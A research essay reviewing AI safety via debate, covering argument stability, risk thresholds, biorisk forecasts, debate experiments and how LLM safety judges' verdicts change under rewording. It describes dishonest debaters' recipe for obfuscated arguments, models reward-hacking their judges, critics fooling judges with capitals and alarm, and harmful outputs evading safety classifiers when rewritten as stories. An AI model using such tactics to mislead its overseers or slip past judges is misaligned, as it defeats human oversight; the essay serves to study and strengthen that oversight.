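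Buhl and colleagues use a notation in which every claim ends in a box for its evidence. They left the stability claim's box blank and wrote that they were not yet sure how to support the claim. The majority-vote construction might have supplied part of the evidence, but the July 2026 correction invalidated it.

Like Brown-Cohen and Irving, Buhl and colleagues saw instability as a threat to usefulness and not to safety, but they conceded that debate would be of little use if a large share of the relevant questions were unstable. They suggested aiming for honesty instead of correctness, or finding a way to turn an unstable M into a stable one that gives the same answers. They also listed whether stability is a problem in practice as a question for experiments.

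### Which cases reach a debate

One reason to expect unstable judgments is that people argue most about close cases. Suppose that systems' risk scores follow a bell curve centered on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 3, and that a judge's assessment is typically off by 0.5. About 13% of the systems then lie within 0.5 of the threshold. If the standard deviation is 1, about 38% do. The argument about a system that close usually has a high ρ, for the same reason that a nearly even split among drug trials does.

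Selecting which cases go to debate can produce the narrower spread. Of 1,000 systems in the wider distribution, 132 are within one judge error of the threshold. If staff settle every case more than 2 units from the threshold without a debate, 495 cases remain, and those 132 make up 27% of them. If staff settle every case more than 1 unit away, 261 remain, and the 132 make up 51%.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a similar argument about lawsuits in 1984. Two sides that agree on how a court would rule can save money by settling, so the disputes that go to trial tend to be close. If both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of these trials, even if the law generally favors one side.

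The comparison has limits. A developer and the public do not have the same amount at stake in a safety review. A company that loses a lot of money with each week of delay may submit a weak safety case in the hope that it passes, so many of the debated cases could be plainly unsafe. People can also disagree because one side has information the other lacks, and a debate that reveals it may show that the case was never close.

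Selection of this kind also raises the share of close cases without changing their number, which is 132 before and after the clear cases drop out. If OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run were adopted, reviewers would see the clear cases as well. Most AI systems never get a safety review because, like spam filters and speech transcription programs, they obviously cannot cause a catastrophe. At the other extreme, a model that has just broken out of its sandbox and attacked another company's servers is equally easy to judge.

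A developer could therefore lower the share of unstable training questions by adding easy ones, but the judges would still have 132 hard cases to decide.

### Safeguards up to the line

Developers can also create close cases by stopping work on a system as soon as it passes. Safeguards cost money, slow models down and make them refuse legitimate requests, so a company has a reason to add them only until the system meets the threshold.

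On the same scale, suppose a system starts well on the dangerous side of the threshold and each safeguard moves it 1 unit towards safety. A developer who stops adding safeguards once the system passes the threshold leaves it between 0 and 1 unit on the safe side. If the final positions are spread evenly over this range, half of the systems are within one judge error of the threshold, however dangerous they were at the start.

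The developer also relies on an assessment to know when to stop, and the assessment has errors. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a system that is still 0.5 units on the dangerous side passes 16% of the time. If the developer makes small changes that have no real effect and has the system assessed three times, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

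A company can avoid this by requiring a margin, or by choosing a setting in which the system would be safe even if the assessment were badly wrong. If its designs average 3 units on the safe side of the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1, only 0.6% of them lie within one typical judge error of the threshold. Reducing that share to one in 1,600 would take an average of about 3.7 units, more than seven times the typical judge error. That is a large margin, but some design changes have large effects.

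Buhl and colleagues describe a deployment that is an attempt at this. Their research agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it questions and let it run for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the whole data center. The final paper goes through several further debates, and the developers use it only if all of them go in its favor. Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake the agent makes is the most harmful one it could make, and argue that successful sabotage would still take many such mistakes.

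In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1% of them are bad, so it makes about ten bad moves. If sabotage takes 100 bad moves, the safety verdict would hold even if the error rate were several times higher than estimated. If it takes only 12, an error rate of 1.2% is enough to put the verdict in doubt. Resets help by preventing bad moves from adding up over weeks.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may not last. The agent could improve during deployment and need fewer moves to do damage. They also think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the condition that a few mistakes do little harm. An agent without an internet connection is less useful, so competition will push companies to give up some of the margin.

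### When the acceptable risk is tiny

High stakes lower the threshold itself. Suppose that deploying a system brings a benefit B if all goes well and a harm H if it goes wrong, which happens with probability p. Holding the system back brings neither. Deployment has a positive expected value when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means when

p < B / (B + H).

If the benefit is worth $1 billion and the harm would cost $1 trillion, p has to be below about 0.1%. If the harm is a million times as large as the benefit, p has to be below about one in a million. A risk-averse person would set the limit even lower.

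*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle of this kind, that a larger possible disaster calls for action at a lower probability. One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disasters. The paper replies that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers have to rely on rough expert judgments. Another objection is that someone could stop any activity by claiming it might cause a big enough catastrophe. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny.

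Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why very low thresholds are hard to work with. When a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe, its estimate holds only if its argument is sound. The actual probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the real risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

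Ord and colleagues argued that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of how often arguments are flawed. A statistical study of medical journals had estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cited the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one type of lithium. A safety case that leaves out one way for a model to cause harm has the same kind of flaw.

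Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety study for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk from one exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, over a million times the risk it estimated. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and observers on any planet would find that their own planet had survived. Two researchers noticed and corrected the gap after the collider had been running for five years.

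Ord and colleagues then asked what it would take to justify running the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society accepted up to 1,000 expected deaths, and there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety report was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for a figure that low. The physicists were far more confident. One spoke of probabilities of disaster below one in 10^40, according to the legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that the chance of a mistake in such a number is much larger than the number.

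The same calculation applies to a safety case for an AI system. If the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and there is a 5% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below 2%. A reviewer who puts it at 1% will approve the system, and one who puts it at 4% will not. They may agree about every test result and still disagree about what happens if the tests missed something, and nobody has data that could settle that.

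Some high-stakes verdicts are stable. If a reviewer puts the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 50%, the risk is 25 times the limit, and no ordinary error would bring it below the limit. "Nobody has shown that this system is safe enough" can be a very stable conclusion. Verdicts are unstable when the risk from a flawed argument is about as large as the limit. Flaws matter less when the limit is high. Ord and colleagues point out that an allowance for flawed arguments might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

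A separate argument for safety can also make approval less sensitive to the estimated chance of catastrophe if the arguments fail. If a second safety case is independent of the first and also has a 5% chance of being flawed, both fail only 0.25% of the time. The chance of catastrophe when both fail could then be as high as 40% before the total exceeded 0.1%, so the reviewers who say 1% and 4% would both approve. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that they would keep their electric charge if they did not, and that if they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars showed that the Earth was safe. Two safety cases for an AI system, like two barriers on one path, lose this benefit if the same oversight undermines both.

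Ord and colleagues considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally risky. This answer helps less with an advanced AI system, because researchers have described plausible ways for one to cause great harm.

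### Forecasts of biological risk

Estimates of biological risk from AI illustrate these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

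The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With measures to stop people from getting around a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator accepts an annual risk of up to 0.5%, and safeguards reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. This leaves the risk just below the limit, as one would expect if developers stop adding safeguards once they meet it. But the experts who estimated the 0.4% had to assume that the safeguards were in place. If there is a 10% chance that the safeguards don't hold, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 1.25%, or about 0.49%. At a 20% chance, it is 0.57%. The risk exceeds the limit once that chance passes about 12%, and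 a reviewer would find it hard to tell 10% from 15%.

Individual forecasts differ far more than this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and experts on a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Any threshold between those two figures would have at least a quarter of the respondents on each side.

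Some of the disagreement came from a lack of shared evidence. After the survey, the respondents saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed all three core tasks, while the median forecasts had been 27% and 12%. Of the 65 respondents who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed notably.

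A detailed model also gives a wide range. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much AI might add to the risk of epidemics started by lone attackers if it gave them substantial practical help and nobody took further precautions. Righetti's central estimate is that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the increase at about $100 billion, the amount of damage he takes from OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths.

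Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, and their medians rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. Righetti describes these as similar to his, which is fair given the uncertainty. But at the same value per death, the reviewers' increase comes to about $50 billion, half the threshold, so their estimates lead to the opposite verdict from his.

We can't tell from these cases how often safety judgments fall near a threshold, since researchers chose to study biological risk partly because experts disagree about it. But the cases do show that the way a threshold is defined affects the margin. If the regulator's rule were that AI may not double the risk, the medians would be easier to judge, because they put the risk at about 1.3 times the baseline with the safeguards and about four times without them. Someone who puts the baseline at 0.005% and someone who puts it at 1% could agree that the safeguards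 prevent a doubling, while disagreeing about whether the risk is below 0.5%.

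## Debate experiments with people and with models

Most debate experiments have recorded only how often the judge reached the right answer, which does not measure stability. A judge can reach the right answer by accepting an argument that one more mistake would have overturned. A judge can also be wrong about a question that has a stable argument, because the truthful debater failed to find it. To measure stability, an experimenter has to know the subclaims and how they support the conclusion, and then test whether the conclusion changes when the judge gets some of the subclaims wrong.

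### The physics debates of 2020

The human experiments grew out of work at OpenAI in 2019. The team wanted non-experts to be able to get correct and helpful answers from experts, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*. For the 2020 debates, Barnes and Christiano used physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one.

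The first judges were workers from an online platform, who were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then used a screening test to select only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but could not solve the problem themselves.

The team also changed the rules whenever the dishonest debaters found a new trick. When these debaters dodged questions, the team made each side state a set of claims and sent one disputed claim to the next round. When they made vague statements and decided later what they had meant, the team let the other side question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after these changes.

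A dishonest debater could build such an argument step by step. He chose a subclaim that supported his answer, sounded like something an honest debater would say, and was probably true if his answer was right but only about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. He then defended that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, he was either defending something true or had collected many useful falsehoods that nobody had challenged.

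The recipe works perfectly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. He can split each of them again with a new statement, which gives four claims. Exactly one is still false, and each is equally likely to be it. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can only guess which one it is.

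A true argument of the same shape has a ρ of 2 at each split. Over ten rounds this compounds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the number of claims at the bottom. Stability saves work only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims per split.

The truthful debaters' arguments were not much better. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that were less than half filled in, and each already had about 30 claims. If a complete argument had 60 claims that all had to be true, and a judge had an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each, the judge would get all of them right only 55% of the time. The debaters also gave similar probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the arguments. Where they disagreed most, one side gave about 100% and the other gave 96%.

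This is the most direct evidence that truthful debaters can lack stable arguments, because the debaters wrote out the structure of their arguments for anyone to inspect. But it comes from a few physics problems. According to the notes on one of the iceberg arguments, the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular claim, because the argument's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest side would then have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. A better-prepared debater might have avoided this problem. A commenter also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically.

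Barnes suggested in 2025 using more independent lines of evidence. A debater could, for example, support a long derivation about icebergs with the result of an experiment with ice in a glass of water. If the experiment alone would justify the answer, a mistake in the derivation would no longer reverse the verdict. We can't tell from the 2020 debates whether the honest side could have done this for most of the problems.

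### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover and the estimator began as copies of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion parameters). Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge at the end of each debate.

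Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. The estimator learned after every iteration from its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover learned after every fifth iteration. Its rewards encouraged it to find subclaims the estimator got wrong and to produce breakdowns that led to correct answers.

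Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, with only hints of early improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou also printed a debate from the three-billion-parameter model. The first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

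Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimization. In theory, truthful play is the best strategy, but training has to find it through small adjustments to a model, guided by noisy rewards. Poor subclaims made the judge's answers less reliable, so the estimator learned from worse data and the prover got a weaker signal. Guan and Hou call the failures structural and not merely a result of small models. Yet they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and they tested nothing larger than eight billion parameters. The experiment therefore can't separate a flaw in the incentives from models that were too weak to play the game.

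It also departed from the protocol by training the estimator only for calibration, instead of in a zero-sum game against the prover. The rewards that Guan and Hou describe leave out the consistency check too.

The study did not measure stability. The "stable decompositions" row in its table of broken assumptions covers whether subclaims stay related to the claim above them, but an argument can stay on topic and still need all ten of its subclaims. To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou had the judge check each final claim several times and take a majority vote. This lowers ε by reducing random mistakes about that claim, but it doesn't change ρ.

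They acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation either, and they kept the debates too short for most forms of it to arise. They propose to start over with claims that a program can verify, train the estimator by itself until it is well calibrated, and only then let the two models compete. Tests with deep arguments and hidden flaws would come last.

### Experiments that measure accuracy

Other debate experiments have had better results, but most of their questions had short, decisive evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes one in which members of the New York University debate team argued about a story that the judge could not read. Judges did significantly better, and were better calibrated, than when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer (consultancy). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play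 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains from training models on reading comprehension, where earlier training had not produced significant gains. In such tasks a debater can often win by quoting the right sentence, so arguments can be short and leave little room for obfuscation.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on a task closer to code review. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the full problem and solution. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference on the other two. Debate helped when the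 critic was better than the judge at recognizing errors and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarizing it.

The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, the score on wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points and the score on right ones by only 4 to 7. Rebuttals brought no measurable further gain, so a single critique was enough.

These results fit the idea that it is easier to make a stable case against something than for it, since a critic needs only one input that breaks the program. A simpler explanation is that the judge in consultancy hears only from the model that wrote the solution and tends to agree with it, so any competent critic would correct that bias. Elasky and colleagues did not break the arguments into subclaims, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

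The same difficulty affects Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition mathematics with a language model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With a critic, accuracy settled at a higher level, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards alone and training on the true answers.

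The critic also learned to fool the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and demanding that it reject solutions because of supposedly catastrophic flaws. In early runs, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critiques. A truthful debater may therefore lose a debate like this because the judge is gullible, not because its argument is unstable. An experiment on stability needs to rule this out, for example by having a stronger judge decide the same debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge in place of true answers when they move on to tasks where true answers aren't available.

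People are also sensitive to presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote 68 debates about detective stories with AI models and asked 369 people to name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. That side gained an average of 8.6 percentage points of support (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so switching the manipulation to the other side would change support for a suspect by about 17 points.

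This shows that the verdicts could change while the facts of the story stayed the same. But Liu and colleagues designed the debates to be close. The innocent suspect was always the one readers had most often wrongly believed guilty, and they kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The result is therefore evidence about ε, the rate at which judges make mistakes, in hard cases where someone is trying to mislead them. To learn about ρ, an experimenter would have to keep the style the same and change the answers to some of the subclaims.

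None of these experiments did that, and none asked whether an AI system was safe. Some work has moved towards disputed questions of fact. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, and it mentions a study that used debate to guide biased judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 200 debates between a true and a false statement and recorded what the judges believed beforehand. Designs like these show whether a judge moves towards the truth, which can happen even when the argument is not stable.

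### An opponent who may object to fragile arguments

A newer protocol could make stability easier to observe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper co-written by Brown-Cohen, gives the opponent two options when the first debater breaks a claim into subclaims. The opponent can dispute a subclaim, or it can show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses at once.

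Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. If the first debater says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers must not really support it. The opponent can pick one at random and has at least a 25% chance of finding a lie, so sixteen debates would expose the lie with 99% probability. If the first debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The opponent instead objects that the argument depends on so narrow a margin, and wins the debate.

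Li and colleagues prove that their protocol works for the same class of questions as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. Soundness holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that if the best breakdown of a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that can only ask for human judgments, without using anything about how they are produced, needs on the order of ρ^d of them to find a flaw. A debate format therefore can't check unstable arguments with few judgments unless it uses some further structure in human judgment.

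Experimenters could estimate what share of safety questions lack stable arguments by giving truthful debaters a set of these questions and counting how often an opponent successfully objects that an argument is unstable. The count would overstate this share, since a debater may fail to find a stable argument that exists. Giving several strong debaters the same question, and counting it as unstable only if all of them fail, would reduce this error.

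### How demanding an experiment should be

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving argued that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had gone into the details of the problem. He wanted more experiments with people, and datasets designed to produce obfuscation.

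Barnes agreed. She asked for well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted researchers to test whether a protocol gets the right answer very reliably. Researchers often test instead whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 76% can be significant, but the 24% still answered wrongly could include every question on which the dishonest side had an obfuscated argument. Irving replied that he had recently made the same point to Pfau, and that this high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of the later ones.

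Deep debates take a lot of effort to run, though, and showing high reliability requires a large sample. If a protocol makes no mistakes in 300 debates, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. The theorem's limit for ρ = 2 and three splits is one unstable question in 1,600. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below this limit, researchers would need to test about 4,800 questions and find no unstable ones. Trained human judges could not realistically handle that many long debates. A small, careful experiment could still show that instability is common, because a handful of failures among 50 questions would be enough.

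Pfau proposes a dataset to test this for questions of judgment. Debaters who have read a textbook proof argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, a question that depends on taste but has a definite answer the experimenter can look up. Pfau thinks that language models already carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to questions that are harder to check, and that the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make this transfer more reliable.

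The test works only if the debaters cannot quote the proof, since a quotation would settle the question. A truthful debater might then offer seven considerations, such as that the book may introduce the theorem shortly beforehand, or that the alternative proof may need an idea found only in a later chapter. If the verdict follows the majority and six of the seven really favor the right answer, ρ is 2. If only four do, ρ is 4, and a mistake about one of them could reverse the verdict.

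If truthful debaters won almost every time, and their conclusions usually survived when the experimenter reversed the answers to one or two considerations, that would be evidence that the arguments are stable. Narrow majorities on most questions would be evidence against stability. Frequent losses by truthful debaters would be too, if skilled mathematicians who wrote their own arguments for the same questions could not do better.

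A judge who knows how mathematicians usually prove a theorem may get the answer right without listening to the debate, so the experimenters would need to record the judge's guess beforehand. They would also need textbooks that use unusual proofs. In those cases, most considerations about what is natural would favor the wrong answer, and a truthful debater might have no stable argument even though the answer is printed on the page.

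## Whether verdicts on single outputs survive rewording and a change of judge

Every debate ends with a judge deciding a small question directly. In AI safety, the most common such question is whether one response, or one action by an AI agent, is acceptable. Developers answer it thousands of times when they test a model, then combine the answers into figures such as the share of harmful responses. Several research groups have measured how often these verdicts change when someone changes a detail that should not matter.

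### How people and models reach a verdict

The simplest way to judge whether an output is safe is to ask people. A group of 173 raters from the United States and India did this for DICES, a dataset of conversations with a chatbot, answering yes, no or unsure when asked whether the chatbot's last response seemed unsafe for any reason. *SimBench* (2025), which reprints the question, counts about 72 answers per conversation. Most projects cannot afford that many. Common practice is to use three to five raters per item and take the majority answer, according to *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023).

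Raters may follow their own sense of what is harmful or apply a written policy. A policy lists what counts as a violation and which exceptions apply, so a disagreement can be traced to a clause.

Because people are slow and expensive, developers now leave most of this work to a language model. This judge model receives a response or a record of an agent's actions, along with instructions and often a policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

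A researcher can test a verdict on a single output by rewriting the output in another style, rewording the judge's instructions, using a different judge, or running the same judge again. If the right answer stays the same, every reversal means one of the two verdicts was wrong. The average error rate across the two sets of verdicts is therefore at least half the share of verdicts that reversed. In a debate, this error rate would be ε, the chance of being wrong about a subclaim, and an unstable argument multiplies that error.

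### The same response in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses to harmful requests. Three people had labeled each response, and by majority vote 50 were harmful and 50 safe. Another language model then rewrote each response three times, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels 99% to 100% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed the content.

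Four judge models built for safety work did less well, especially on the stories. HarmBench's judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses when they read like stories, compared with 6 in the original style. ShieldGemma missed 35 instead of 25, and WildGuard missed 6 instead of 1. LLaMA Guard moved slightly the other way and flagged 9 safe responses instead of 6. Across harmful and safe responses together, the story style reversed at least 16 of the 100 verdicts for HarmBench's judge, 13 for ShieldGemma, 8 for WildGuard and 4 for LLaMA Guard. These are minimums because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

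With 50 harmful responses, these numbers are rough. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that most public safety tests have 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use a fraction of them. If 75 of 150 prompts draw a harmful response, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, even if the judge never makes a mistake. The verdict on the model would be uncertain if the safety threshold fell in that range.

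### The same instructions in other words

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the responses fixed and varied the judge's instructions. Six models each responded to 400 harmful requests, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed all the responses under 12 prompts. Every prompt defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful act. Half of the prompts told the judge to assess each claim separately, and half asked for an overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

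The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, compared with only 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Most of the variation came from the wording, and one of the three wordings produced higher rates than the other two for most models. In the prompts that assigned a role, this wording described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another used "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang suggests that such phrases affect how strict the judge is.

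Suppose a company released a model only if the judge called fewer than 10% of its responses harmful. With Zhang's figures, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 would pass under all 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3 would fail under all 12, and Kimi K2.5 would pass under six and fail under six. The outcome would depend on the wording only for models whose harmful rates were close to 10%.

The type of request also matters. The share of harmful verdicts on copyright requests moved by 39.6 percentage points between prompts, but by only 4.3 points on chemical and biological requests and 3.5 on cybercrime. Copyright requests are a quarter of the set, so that swing alone would move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate for the six models moved by about 12. Zhang thinks copyright is sensitive because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm. The share for harassment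 requests did not move, but the judge found no harmful responses to them. Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so could not say which prompt was the most accurate.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, checked more strictly that their changes preserved meaning. Their judges read records of what AI agents had done, along with a safety policy. The team rewrote the policy by restructuring its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared the versions and had to agree that the rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and risk level.

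The team also ran each original prompt three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model give the same output every time, to measure how often the verdict changes without rewording. Finally, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The tests used 500 records for the main judge and 200 to 300 for the others, except the policy test, which used 200 per judge.

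| Judge | Verdicts changed on a plain rerun | Changed after an equivalent rewrite | Changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength", but their numbers don't support this. The lenient policy changed four to eleven times as many verdicts as an equivalent rewrite did. All but one of those 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have, so the judges clearly respond to what the policy says. Their sensitivity to rewording is smaller but still serious. Gemini 3 Flash's 8.7% flip rate means that it was wrong at least 4% of the time, on average, if each record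 has a right answer. In a debate with ρ = 2 and four splits, a 4% error at the bottom could become 64% at the top.

This figure is probably too pessimistic for a debate, where the final claim should be much simpler than a complete agent record. The sample was also harder than usual. Weng and colleagues used 300 records from ASSEBench, which has separate human labels for strict and lenient standards. They made half the sample ambiguous, meaning that the two labels differed, compared with about 10% of the full set. But even on the clear records, rewriting changed 2.7% to 6.5% more verdicts than rerunning did for the four smaller judges.

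GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than after a rerun. Its remaining inconsistency was random, and a company can reduce that by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Repetition does not help with a wording that makes the judge stricter, because the judge will be just as strict on every run. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 older judges which of two responses was safer. Eight of the judges changed almost no verdicts between runs, and the other three changed 3.1% to 5.7%.

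### A different judge

Replacing the judge changes more verdicts than rewording its instructions. In Weng and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of the records. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models that labeled the same responses from BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

A network of government AI safety institutes has also compared judge models with people. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, and the tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Two judge models assessed what the agents did, and human annotators assessed it separately. One judge disagreed with the annotators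 on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

The judges were usually more lenient than the people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Some disagreements came from the judges' mistakes. One judge acknowledged that an agent had started a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. In another case, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Other disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the people failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

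The annotators did not always agree with one another. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. In borderline cases, some chose pass or fail and others marked the case as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks before testing.

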